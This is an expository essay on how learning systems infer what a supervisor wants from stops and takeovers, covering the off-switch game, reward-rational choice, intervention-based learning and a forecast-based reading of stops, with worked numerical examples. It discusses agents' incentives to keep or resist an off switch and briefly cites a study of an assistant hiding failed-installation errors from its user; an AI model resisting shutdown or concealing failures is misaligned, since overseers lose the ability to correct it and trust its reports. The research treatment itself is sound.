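# Stop signals as evidence of what a supervisor expected an agent to do

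## How a stop is used to learn what a person wants

Many machines that act on their own are watched by a person who can stop them. A safety driver brakes a self-driving car, an operator presses the red button on a robot arm, or a user cancels a software assistant's job halfway through. Here the machine, whether a robot, a vehicle or a program, is the *agent*, and the person watching is the *supervisor*. A *stop* is any act by which the supervisor ends what the agent is doing. If the supervisor then takes the controls, the stop is also a *takeover*.

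Over the past decade, researchers have built methods that use stops to estimate what a supervisor wants, so that the supervisor does not have to stop the same mistake twice. These methods usually infer from a stop that the supervisor disliked what the agent was about to do. But the stop prevented that behavior, so the supervisor was reacting to what they expected the agent to do. What a learner can conclude from a stop therefore depends on what the supervisor expected and how accurate that expectation was.

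### Reward functions, policies and trajectories

A *reward function* is a rule that scores behavior by how much the supervisor wants it. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, which leads to a new state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. The score of a trajectory is usually the sum of the scores of its steps. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the example of a robot that has to get past a rug. Its reward function has one weight for avoiding the rug, one for not getting it dirty and one for reaching the goal, and the best route depends on these weights.

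People are bad at setting the weights of a reward function. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives the example of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and adds that the right objective also differs from person to person. The alternative is to infer the reward function from what people do. The oldest version, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behavior scores well. Copying the demonstrated actions would give little guidance in situations that nobody demonstrated, whereas a reward function can score any trajectory. Later methods added other evidence, such as a choice between two trajectories or a push on the robot's arm, and a stop is also evidence of this kind.

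### The off-switch game

The idea that a stop is evidence about the objective goes back to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which analyzes when an agent has a reason to leave its off switch working. An agent that is certain of its objective usually has no such reason, since it achieves nothing once it is off. The paper therefore models an agent that is uncertain about what the supervisor wants and treats the supervisor's decision as evidence about it.

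The game lasts one round. The agent has a single action, $a$, worth $U_a$ to the supervisor. The supervisor knows $U_a$, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent can carry out $a$ at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce $a$ and wait. If it waits, the supervisor either lets $a$ go ahead or switches the agent off, which is again worth 0. A rational supervisor lets $a$ go ahead exactly when $U_a \geq 0$.

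Suppose the agent gives a 75% chance to $U_a = 4$ and a 25% chance to $U_a = -4$. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 3, because the supervisor blocks the bad case. In general, with a rational supervisor, waiting beats the agent's next best option by

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U_a \mid U_a>0]\Pr(U_a>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U_a \mid U_a<0]\Pr(U_a<0)\,\},$$

the smaller of the expected good that the supervisor lets through and the expected harm that the supervisor blocks. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks that $a$ could turn out either way.

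When a rational supervisor stops an action, the agent also learns that $U_a$ is certainly negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a supervisor who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, and lets $a$ through with probability $1/(1+\exp(-U_a/\beta))$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta = 4$ in the example above, the supervisor stops the bad action 73% of the time and the good one 27% of the time. A stop then raises the probability that the action was bad from 25% to about 48%, rather than to 100%. In the limit of very large $\beta$, stops are random and the agent learns nothing from them.

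Both versions depend on the supervisor knowing what the action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which extends the game to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, states that the human knows the utility of $a$ and the robot does not. This is reasonable within the game, since the agent announces $a$ and there is nothing more to know. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues informally describe a supervisor who watches the agent, gets some idea of what it may do and makes a "somewhat informed choice". They left uncertainty about the agent's plans to future work.

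### Versions in which the supervisor knows less

Follow-up work first relaxed other assumptions of the game, such as identical payoffs, a single round and free feedback. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) later dropped the assumption that the supervisor knows everything the agent knows. In their *Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, each player sees only part of the situation.

The main example is about deleting files. Only the supervisor knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

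| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks first, a supervisor on version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 and −5, an average of −1, and should stop the agent. On version 2.0 the average is +2, and the supervisor should let the code run. Half of the stops on version 1.0 are then *unnecessary stops*, meaning stops of behavior that would have turned out well, because the code was legacy code and would have earned +3. The supervisor reasoned correctly, but an agent that applied the logic of the original game would wrongly conclude that legacy code does harm on version 1.0. The agent may conclude only that the average over the cases the supervisor considered possible was below zero.

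If the agent always asks, the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A supervisor who knows the agent does this can infer from being asked that the code is modern. A stop on version 1.0 then means that the action was bad, as in the original game. The conclusion a stop supports therefore depends on what the supervisor could infer about the agent.

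Garber and colleagues also analyze a simpler supervisor, who ignores the hint in the question and lets the action go ahead when

$$\mathbb{E}[u_a(S) - u_o(S) \mid O^{H} = o^{H}] > 0.$$

Here $S$ is the true state of the world, $u_a(S)$ and $u_o(S)$ are the payoffs with and without the action, and $o^{H}$ is what the supervisor observed. The true state affects the decision only through that observation.

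Two later variants address only whether an agent will accept a stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the partially observable game and extends it to many steps. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the agent estimates the supervisor's utilities from signals. When the supervisor is not fully rational, the agent leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those utilities.

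### The formula for "off"

A robot halfway across a room has more left to do than a single announced action. Jeon and colleagues noted that earlier work had not explained how to learn a reward function from a robot being switched off, and they proposed a method. It treats any human behavior as a choice from a set of options and assigns each option a trajectory that a reward function can score.

For a stop there are two options, "off" and doing nothing, so the set is $\mathcal{C} = \{\text{off}, -\}$. Doing nothing gets the trajectory $\xi_R$, which is what the agent has done so far followed by the rest of what it was going to do. "Off" gets what the agent did up to the moment $t$ of the stop, followed by standing still in the state it had reached until the time horizon runs out. Jeon and colleagues write this second trajectory as $\xi_R^{0:t}\,\xi_R^t \dots \xi_R^t$; call it $\xi_{\text{off}}$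 for short. The probability of a stop is then

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{off} \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta \cdot r(\xi_{\text{off}}))}{\exp(\beta \cdot r(\xi_{\text{off}})) + \exp(\beta \cdot r(\xi_R))}.$$

The left side is the probability that the supervisor chooses "off" from $\mathcal{C}$ if $r$ is the reward function the supervisor has in mind. On the right, $r(\xi)$ is the total score of a trajectory, and the exponential function $\exp$ turns scores into positive numbers whose ratio gives the odds. The *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ measures how reliably the supervisor picks the better option. When $\beta$ is 0, the supervisor is equally likely to pick either option, and when it is large, the supervisor almost always picks the one with the higher score. In the off-switch game, a larger $\beta$ instead means a less reliable supervisor.

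To learn from a stop, the agent starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies each by the probability of a stop under that candidate, and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, a robot is about to cross the rug on its way to the goal, and it thinks two candidates are equally likely. Under the first, the rug does not matter, and going on is worth 5 more than standing still. Under the second, dirtying the rug reduces the reward by 8, and going on is worth 3 less than standing still. With $\beta = 1$, a stop has probability 0.007 under the first candidate and 0.95 under the second, so a single stop raises the probability of the second from 50% to 99%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same stop raises it only to 60%.

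What the learner infers therefore depends heavily on $\beta$, which researchers often set by convention. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating $\beta$ harms learning more than underestimating it. When a person makes a poor choice, the probability that the learner assigns to that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises.

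The two trajectories in the formula are identical up to time $t$, and this shared part contains everything the supervisor watched the agent do. If the score of a trajectory is the sum of the scores of its steps, the shared part cancels. The stop is then evidence only about how standing still compares with the rest of $\xi_R$, which never took place.

Even if its assumptions hold, the formula extracts little information from each stop. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula unchanged and compares stops with demonstrations, corrections and choices between trajectories. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, stops left the widest range of possible reward functions. They also ranked last when the amount of feedback was unlimited.

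### Penalizing the moment of the stop

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler method that needs no model of the supervisor's choice. The agent gets a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to collect more reward, then teaches the agent to avoid situations that lead to interventions. The supervisor need not be good at the task, since noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. However, the method requires the supervisor to intervene more often when the agent acts badly.

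Luo and colleagues tested that requirement with two kinds of simulated supervisor. The first intervened at random, and the second intervened with high probability (0.95, for instance) when its own action would have been better than the agent's by some margin. On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, the method averaged a score of 78 with the second kind and 35 with the first. On a simulated walking task with the strongest experts, the scores were nearly equal, at 109 against 107, so timing matters more in some settings than in others. When a real person supervised a robot arm, the arm learned to insert a peg every time within six rounds, which took about 20 minutes.

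The better of the two simulated supervisors compares the actions using a function that gives the long-run value of whatever the agent is doing, much as the supervisor in the off-switch game knows $U_a$. When Luo and colleagues made this function less accurate, the learned policies got worse.

The fixed penalty also differs from the "off" formula in that it applies to a step the agent has already taken. If the supervisor reacts late, this may be the wrong step. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that drifts off its path until the supervisor takes control just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid hitting trees but may never learn to avoid drifting. Penalizing more of the preceding steps would cover the drift, but it would also penalize actions that were fine. The paper's method uses supervisors' rough estimates of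 how late they reacted to decide which stretches of behavior to rank as worse.

### A path the supervisor may not have seen

In the "off" formula, $\xi_R$ stands for the rejected alternative. In practice, a learner sets it to the *planned path*, the path the agent had computed at the moment of the stop. Under this *planned-path reading*, the supervisor preferred halting to the agent's planned path. This is convenient because the agent has the planned path in memory but has no record of the supervisor's thoughts. However, it treats the supervisor as if they knew the planned path. If the robot meant to turn aside just before the rug and the supervisor expected it to drive straight on, the formula counts the stop as evidence against turning aside.

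In Ghosal and colleagues' variant, the supervisor picks a stopping time from all the moments along the trajectory, and they explicitly assume that the person can observe the robot's planned trajectory. Other work mostly leaves this assumption unstated. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use 876 takeovers by people supervising a robot arm. They rank each corrected path above the "unexecuted planned continuation" and call this preference for the correction an established assumption. The rankings were good evidence of where the person wanted the arm to go. However, this only weakly supports the assumption, because a takeover, unlike a bare stop, also supplies a path that the person chose.

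Jeon and colleagues interpret a person's punishment of a robot by comparing the robot's trajectory with the one the person expected, reasoning that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. They could have interpreted "off" the same way, but did not.

Dragan had already identified the approximation in 2017, describing models in which people "got access to the robot's planned trajectory", and then relaxed it. In the relaxed model, people assume that the robot pursues, more or less competently, the reward function they attribute to it, and they predict its actions on that basis. Dragan used this model to design motions whose first steps let people predict the rest. Dragan discusses shutdown orders earlier in the same article, among the models that still rely on the approximation.

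## Why a stop depends on the forecast and not on the true continuation

A delivery robot rolls down a hospital corridor toward a parked trolley. Its planned path passes the trolley on the left, where a nurse is about to step out of a door. Once its camera detected the nurse, the robot would brake, wait and then pass on the right. The supervisor, walking some way behind, knows none of this and presses stop because the robot seems to be heading straight for the trolley.

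The *true continuation* is what the robot would have done, and what would have followed, if nobody had stopped it. Here the robot would have paused and then passed on the right, whereas its planned path was to pass on the left. The supervisor's *forecast* is what they believe the robot might do next and what might follow, with the probability they give each possibility, perhaps a 70% chance of hitting the trolley and a 30% chance of a late swerve. On the planned-path reading, the supervisor preferred halting to a pass on the left, which they had never considered, while on the *forecast reading* they preferred halting to a probable collision.

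### How well a plan predicts what the agent does

Robots routinely depart from their planned paths. Many current control models predict a batch of future actions from one camera image, carry out the first part, then predict a new batch. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a robot control model called π0 predicts 50 actions at a time. At 20 actions per second, it replans after 16 actions, so the robot follows only the first 0.8 seconds of a 2.5-second plan. At 50 actions per second, it replans after 25, so the robot follows only the first half-second of a one-second plan.

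Within that short window, the plan is a good guide to what the robot will do, because new observations do not change the sequence unless something interrupts it. Beyond the window, the plan is only a guess about what the robot will decide later. *What Makes a VLA Reactive* (2026), which studies robots that have to handle moving objects, notes that frequent replanning can make a robot more responsive but requires more computation and creates more joins between separately generated batches. A robot that replans more often also carries out less of each planned path. A supervisor who wants to prevent a collision two seconds away is worried about a part of the path that the robot has not settled yet.

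Software agents also stray from their plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare*, had three language models write a plan for each task and then work through the task step by step with the plan in view. A run counted as faithful if it matched every checkable step in the declared order, with other actions allowed in between. The share of faithful runs ranged from 12% for one model on software repair to 68% for another on web tasks. The models followed long plans least often. On Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, they followed 25% to 39% of plans with four or five steps, but 4% to 11% of plans with more than ten. A single missed step makes a run unfaithful, so many of the unfaithful runs may have strayed only a little. Even so, a learner that scores the plan as written is scoring a sequence of steps that usually would not have happened in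 full.

Sometimes the plan comes from the people who built the agent. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examines 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight versions of its instructions. The standard version contains a plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. Nothing enforces this plan. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, while Devstral-small kept to the order but added its own steps. A supervisor who has read the instructions may well expect the agent to follow them, in which case their forecast matches the plan but differs from the true continuation.

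### The argument

A learner that knows its plan is unreliable might try to do better by working out what the agent would really have done. That would replace the planned path with the true continuation, which has no better claim to explain the stop. The argument is short:

1. When the supervisor stops the agent, the continuation has not happened.
2. A person can respond only to what they have seen and what they believe.
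3. So, given what the supervisor had seen and believed, the true continuation adds nothing to the explanation of the stop.

The first premise needs clarifying for cases where the supervisor stops an agent partway through something bad, such as when it has deleted three files and has seven to go. The supervisor has seen the first three deletions, and they may well explain the stop. The other seven belong to the continuation, so the supervisor could at most have expected them.

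The second premise is widely accepted in the philosophy of action, where the standard examples involve people who are wrong. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes what motivates Othello, the supposed infidelity, from what explains the killing, the fact that he believes in it. Likewise, the supervisor in the corridor might say, "I stopped it because it was going to hit the trolley," when it would in fact have missed. The supervisor's belief that it was going to hit the trolley still explains the stop.

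Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable but false belief can give someone a good reason to act. In a much-discussed case from Bernard Williams, a person is about to drink a glass of petrol, reasonably believing it is gin and tonic. Objectivists hold that the person has no reason to drink it, since only the facts count, while perspectivists hold that the reasonable belief supplies one. They would disagree in the same way about a supervisor who stops a robot that would have passed safely. But that disagreement is about whether the stop was justified. Calling the stop unnecessary judges it against the true continuation, but doesn't explain why the supervisor made it.

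Economists face the same difficulty when they infer what people want from what they choose. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) illustrates what philosophers call the argument from belief with the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste after mistaking it for avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what Sam eats next. The observer can infer a preference from the choice only by describing the options as Sam saw them. Beck adds that standard models of consumer choice usually leave beliefs out, because they assume that consumers know everything relevant about the options. The planned-path reading makes the same assumption about supervisors, who are less able than most shoppers to know their options, because one of the two, letting the agent continue, has an outcome that hasn't happened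 yet.

The conclusion also has an exact form. In the theory of causal models, one fact *screens off* a second from a third if, once the first is known, learning the second does not change the probability of the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the term to Hans Reichenbach. Write $O$ for what the supervisor has seen, $F$ for their forecast, $r$ for the reward function they have in mind and $\xi_{\text{true}}$ for the true continuation. The claim is then

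$$\mathbb{P}(\text{stop} \mid O, F, r, \xi_{\text{true}}) = \mathbb{P}(\text{stop} \mid O, F, r).$$

The agent's policy and surroundings produce the behavior that the supervisor sees. That behavior shapes the supervisor's forecast, and the forecast leads to the stop. The same policy and surroundings also determine the true continuation, so the stop and the true continuation share causes, but neither causes the other.

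The equation would fail if information about the agent's future could influence the stop without passing through the supervisor. This happens when a sensor cuts the power because an obstacle is too close, but then the sensor, not the supervisor, stopped the agent. The equation still holds when the supervisor reacts to cues they could not put into words, such as a change in the sound of a motor, because $O$ includes everything that reached the supervisor's senses.

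### When the supervisor's forecasts are good

One objection is that supervisors base their forecasts on experience. Someone who has watched the same robot arm for months knows how it tends to behave, and when that person reaches for the stop button, something usually is about to go wrong.

There is evidence that people keep track of how an agent behaves when they give it feedback. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports experiments in which people trained an agent with numerical ratings that depended on its current policy as well as on the action. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a review, says that a trainer typically praises a small improvement warmly at first and stops once the agent makes it every time. The trainer evidently has some idea of what the agent normally does. In *When Your AIs Deceive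 You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues point out that a person who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its surroundings could give correct feedback without watching it, by working out how well that policy does on average, though they call this extreme case unrealistic.

Once the supervisor's forecast is known, the true continuation gives no further information about whether the supervisor will stop the agent. A learner that does not know the forecast can treat a stop as evidence about it. If forecasts tend to match what the agent would do, the stop is also evidence about what the agent would have done, though this evidence is weaker when the forecasts are less accurate.

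Suppose a robot would break something on 10% of its trips past a shelf, and the supervisor stops it whenever they expect a breakage. One supervisor foresees 90% of the real breakages and wrongly expects one on 10% of the safe trips. When this supervisor presses stop, the chance that the robot was about to break something rises from 10% to 50%. Another supervisor foresees 60% of the breakages and wrongly expects one on 30% of the safe trips, so their stop raises the chance to only 18%. If a supervisor expects breakages equally often on safe and unsafe trips, the chance stays at 10%. In general, a stop cannot carry more information about the true continuation than the supervisor's observations and beliefs did, because the true continuation is connected to the stop only through them. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory.

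The forecast's accuracy matters less for learning what the supervisor *wants*, as long as the learner knows what the forecast was. If the supervisor expected the robot to break something, the stop is good evidence that they did not want that, even if the robot would have missed the shelf by a meter. The 2017 study ends with a related suggestion, that researchers examine how people model an agent's policy and how that model differs from the actual policy.

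### The forecast formula

The "off" formula needs only one change to take account of this. Where it has the score of the planned path, the new version has the average score of the futures that the supervisor considered possible, each weighted by the probability they gave it:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{stop} \mid r, F) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\big(r(\xi_{\text{off}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim F}[r(\xi)]\big)\big)}.$$

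As before, $\xi_{\text{off}}$ is the trajectory that ends in standing still, and $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. $\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim F}$ is the average over trajectories $\xi$ drawn from the forecast $F$, each of which begins with what the supervisor believes the agent has done so far. The function is logistic, so it equals one half when halting and going on look equally good and rises toward one as halting looks better. If the supervisor is certain that the agent will follow its planned path, $F$ contains only that path and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

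The formalism that Jeon and colleagues proposed in 2020 already allows this version. Their *grounding function*, the rule that assigns behavior to each option, can in its general form return a probability distribution over trajectories, which the formula then averages over. For instance, they assign the instruction to avoid the rug a uniform distribution over all the trajectories that stay off it. They assigned the planned path to the option of doing nothing. Assigning the forecast to that option instead gives the forecast formula.

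The behavior in a comparison also does not need to have happened. In their treatment of punishment, the trajectory that the person expected is "not necessarily observed". However, they use a single expected trajectory, which would usually not be enough for stops. A supervisor may think a safe pass is more likely than a crash and still stop the robot because of the risk of a crash. A formula that kept only the most likely future would leave out that risk.

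The closest published work to the forecast formula is about past behavior. Lang and colleagues study people who choose the better of two pieces of an AI system's work without seeing everything the system did. In their main example, an assistant installs software and can hide its error messages from the user. A user who sees no error has to guess whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. The probability that the user prefers one piece of work is then a logistic function of the difference in *expected* score, with the expectation taken over what the user believes happened. They note that this is an instance of the 2020 formalism with the user's belief as the grounding function. The forecast formula takes the expectation over beliefs about the future in the same way.

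A learner that ignores those beliefs also fails in a similar way. Lang and colleagues prove that a standard learner then favors behavior that looks good to the user over behavior that is good. If the learner is given the beliefs and accounts for them, the user's choices are sometimes enough to identify what the user wants, but sometimes leave it ambiguous even with unlimited data. Lang and colleagues concede that real people do not follow a logistic rule, but they consider the rule an optimistic assumption and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

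*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) is closer to the case of a stop because it studies how people compare pieces of behavior that break off before the end. In its example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. One short path leads away from the treasure to the left edge. A person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right, will prefer this path. A learner that assumes the person knows the grid will infer that there is something valuable at the left edge. This mistakes a false belief for a goal, as the planned-path reading can.

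Marklund and Van Roy address this by scoring each path by the rewards along it plus $V(s_T)$, the value the person expects to follow from the state $s_T$ where the path breaks off. The learner estimates the rewards and the expected values together. They prove that if the person ranks paths by imagining the future after each one, then under fairly mild conditions any pair of estimates that fits all the person's preferences contains a reward function that correctly captures the person's goals, even when the imagined futures are wrong.

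This method can learn little from stops alone. It can separate goals from beliefs because the paths offered contain different observed steps. With a stop, the observed steps cancel, as they do in the "off" formula, and only the supervisor's estimates of the future remain. The learner has to get the forecast from another source, such as a separate model of what the supervisor expects the robot to do. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) trains such a model alongside the robot's policy.

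### A plate and a vase

The choice of reading can matter a lot. Suppose a robot is carrying a plate across a room on a route that runs close to a vase. The planned path clears the vase, and the robot would in fact pass it safely, so in this case the plan and the true continuation agree. The supervisor stops the robot just before it reaches the vase.

The learner considers two hypotheses, which it thinks equally likely before the stop, and sets $\beta$ to 0.5.

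- **Hypothesis A:** the supervisor wants the plate delivered and the vase intact. A safe pass is worth +2, a broken vase −10 and halting 0.
- **Hypothesis B:** the supervisor dislikes this route, perhaps because it crosses a freshly mopped floor, and does not care about the vase. Going on is worth −3 whatever happens, and halting is again worth 0.

On the planned-path reading, the supervisor turned down a safe pass. Under A, that pass was worth 2 more than halting, so a stop has probability $1/(1+e^{1})$, or 27%. Under B, halting was worth 3 more than the pass, so a stop has probability $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or 82%. Dividing 0.82 by the sum of 0.82 and 0.27 gives B a probability of 75%, so the learner concludes that the supervisor probably dislikes the route.

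Now suppose the supervisor thought the robot had a 60% chance of breaking the vase. Under A, the supervisor valued going on at $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times (-10) = -5.2$, so the probability of a stop is $1/(1+e^{-2.6})$, or 93%. Under B, it is still 82%. The probability of B after a stop is now 0.82 divided by the sum of 0.82 and 0.93, or 47%, which makes the stop very slight evidence against a dislike of the route.

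| Supervisor's forecast of a broken vase | Expected value of going on under A | Probability of a stop under A | Probability of B after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.0 | 27% | 75% |
| 10% | +0.8 | 40% | 67% |
| 30% | −1.6 | 69% | 54% |
| 60% | −5.2 | 93% | 47% |
| 100% | −10.0 | 99% | 45% |

The top row is the planned-path reading. The verdict changes when the forecast chance of a breakage passes 5 in 12, or about 42%, because at that point going on looks equally bad under A and B, and the stop is no evidence for either. Even if the supervisor is certain of a breakage, the probability of B falls only to 45%. A frightened supervisor would stop the robot under either hypothesis, so the stop is weak evidence about the route.

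Knowing the robot better would not help the learner here. A perfect simulation of what the robot would have done would show a safe pass, so the planned-path calculation would again give 75%. More stops would increase the error. After five stops like this one, treated as independent evidence and with the same forecast each time, the probability of B is 99.6% under the planned-path reading and 34% under the forecast reading.

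The forecast also changes what it means when the supervisor does nothing. If the supervisor lets the robot pass, the planned-path reading lowers the probability of B to 20%, since a person with hypothesis A's values would be happy with a safe pass. But if the supervisor expected a 60% chance of breakage, a person with those values would nearly always have pressed stop. Letting the robot pass then raises the probability of B to 73%, because it suggests that the supervisor does not care much about the vase.

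This example takes the supervisor's 60% forecast of breakage as given. A real learner would be unsure of it, but can average over the possibilities. If it gives even odds to a supervisor who expects a safe pass and one who expects a 60% chance of breakage, the probability of a stop under A is 60%, the average of 27% and 93%, and B comes out at 58%. An uncertain learner should therefore draw a weaker conclusion than the planned-path reading does.

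### How likely the harm has to look

It is tempting to sum up the forecast reading by saying that the supervisor stopped the robot because they thought it would break the vase. The stop does not show that much. Under hypothesis A, if $p$ is the probability that the supervisor gives to a breakage, going on is worth

$$2(1-p) - 10p = 2 - 12p,$$

which falls below zero once $p$ exceeds 1/6. A supervisor who puts the chance of a breakage at 20% thinks a safe pass four times as likely, and still does better to press stop.

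Doctors know this reasoning as the *threshold model*, which gives the probability of disease above which it makes sense to treat a patient without further tests. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, state the classic version as

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H},$$

where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ the net harm of treating someone who does not. For the vase, $B$ is the 10 points that a stop saves when the vase would have broken, and $H$ is the 2 points it wastes when the pass would have been safe. The threshold is again one in six.

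The threshold for stopping depends on the stakes. If the vase were an heirloom and breaking it lost 100 points, stopping would be worthwhile at a 2% chance of breakage. If stopping lost a point, say because the food gets cold, the original threshold would rise from one in six to one in four. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes similar variation among clinicians, who may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it is not very probable, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

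A low threshold also means that a good supervisor will make many unnecessary stops. Suppose a supervisor under hypothesis A faces five passes and correctly gives each a 20% chance of a breakage. Stopping all five will interrupt four safe passes on average, so 80% of the stops will turn out to be unnecessary. Each stop is still the better choice, because letting all five passes go ahead would on average earn 8 points from the safe passes and lose 10 on the vase, for a total of −2, compared with 0 for stopping them all.

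A stop also does not prove that the forecast was above the threshold. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a supervisor under hypothesis A who is sure of a safe pass still presses stop 27% of the time, because the formula allows for mistakes. With $\beta$ at 5, the same supervisor would press it about once in 22,000 passes. A learner that knew $\beta$ was 5 could therefore take a stop as strong evidence that the supervisor had put the chance of a breakage near one in six or higher.

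## Stops that do not come from a forecast of bad behavior

People also stop agents when they expect nothing to go wrong. They lose patience with a robot that keeps missing its grasp, take the wheel because their exit is coming up, or change their minds about what they want. The forecast formula compares what the supervisor expects if the agent continues with what follows if it halts. Some of these stops fit that comparison once it includes the options the supervisor actually had. Others have a cause the formula omits, so a learner using it would misread them. A stop that depended only on what the supervisor had already seen, and not on what they expected, would be a genuine counterexample.

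### Stalled progress

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people react to what has already happened. Eight people who had experience controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated arm while it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. They could take over at any time with a handheld controller. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps.

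To see what set takeovers apart, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained an expert policy for each task and used it to compute $V^*(s)$, the value of a state $s$ if the expert took over from there. Since only success earned a reward, and later success counted for less, $V^*$ is in effect a measure of how close the arm was to finishing. Progress over the last $k$ steps is then

$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}).$$

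Takeovers followed stretches in which this progress had stalled or turned negative. Compared with what the expert would have done, the quality of the arm's current action was nearly the same at takeovers as at other moments. This contradicts the rule used by the better simulated supervisor in RLIF, which intervened based only on how good the current action was.

However, the measure of action quality assumes that the expert takes over right after the action. If a reward shrinks by 1% for each step of delay, an action that achieves nothing is still worth 99% as much as the best one. An arm that would repeat the same useless movement forever therefore scores well at every step, even though a supervisor who expects it to continue has good reason to step in.

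Stalls also predict interventions only weakly. A rule that predicted an intervention whenever recent progress fell below a threshold caught 61% of the interventions in held-out data, but only 17.5% of its predictions were right. That compares with 8.4% for random guesses at the observed intervention rate and 11.4% for a rule based on the current action. The study's procedure may have strengthened the pattern, since participants learned an intervention protocol beforehand and stepped in when they judged that the arm was failing or making too little progress.

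A stall can lead to a stop by worsening the forecast. Suppose a supervisor starts out 80% sure that an arm knows how to grasp a can, in which case each attempt succeeds half the time. Otherwise it never succeeds. The arm now misses several times in a row:

| Misses so far | Probability that the arm cannot do it | Probability that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
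| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% |

The fifth attempt may look exactly like the first, but the supervisor now expects much less of it. On this view, the forecast reading explains the finding, including why the current action mattered so little.

The stall could also cause the stop directly. Some supervisors may follow a fixed rule, such as stepping in after three misses, or stop the arm out of annoyance even though they think it is about to succeed. The forecast formula could not account for such stops, because the steps the supervisor has already watched cancel out of it. A learner using it would attribute the stop to expected behavior that the supervisor did not mind. The planned-path reading has the same problem, since it also leaves out the past. The screening-off argument would still hold, because it takes into account everything the supervisor has seen, including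 the stall.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the forecast while keeping the past the same. Supervisors would watch an arm that either had just missed three times or had moved smoothly so far. They would also receive a message, of a kind that had proved reliable in earlier trials, predicting whether the next attempt would succeed. The instructions could not mention progress. If stalls lead to stops only by changing the forecast, a prediction of success should make stops equally rare for both arms. If people still stopped the stalled arm more often, either the stall itself mattered to them or they did not believe the message. To find out which, experimenters could ask a separate group how likely they thought success was, so that the question would not affect anyone's decision to stop.

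### Takeovers by drivers who want something else

Drivers often take over from assistance systems that steer and control speed, because they have to supervise these systems and can override them at any moment. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the system disengaged to ten seconds after.

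In the dataset, 60% of takeovers came with a maneuver: 4,192 with turns, 3,090 with stops at lights and signs, and 2,581 with lane changes. Wang and Zhou excluded these, along with unclear cases, because the braking and steering that a turn requires would have obscured how drivers respond to the system itself. They kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car stayed in its lane or followed another vehicle. The boundary is not sharp, since team members who relabeled 325 clips without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels 79% of the time.

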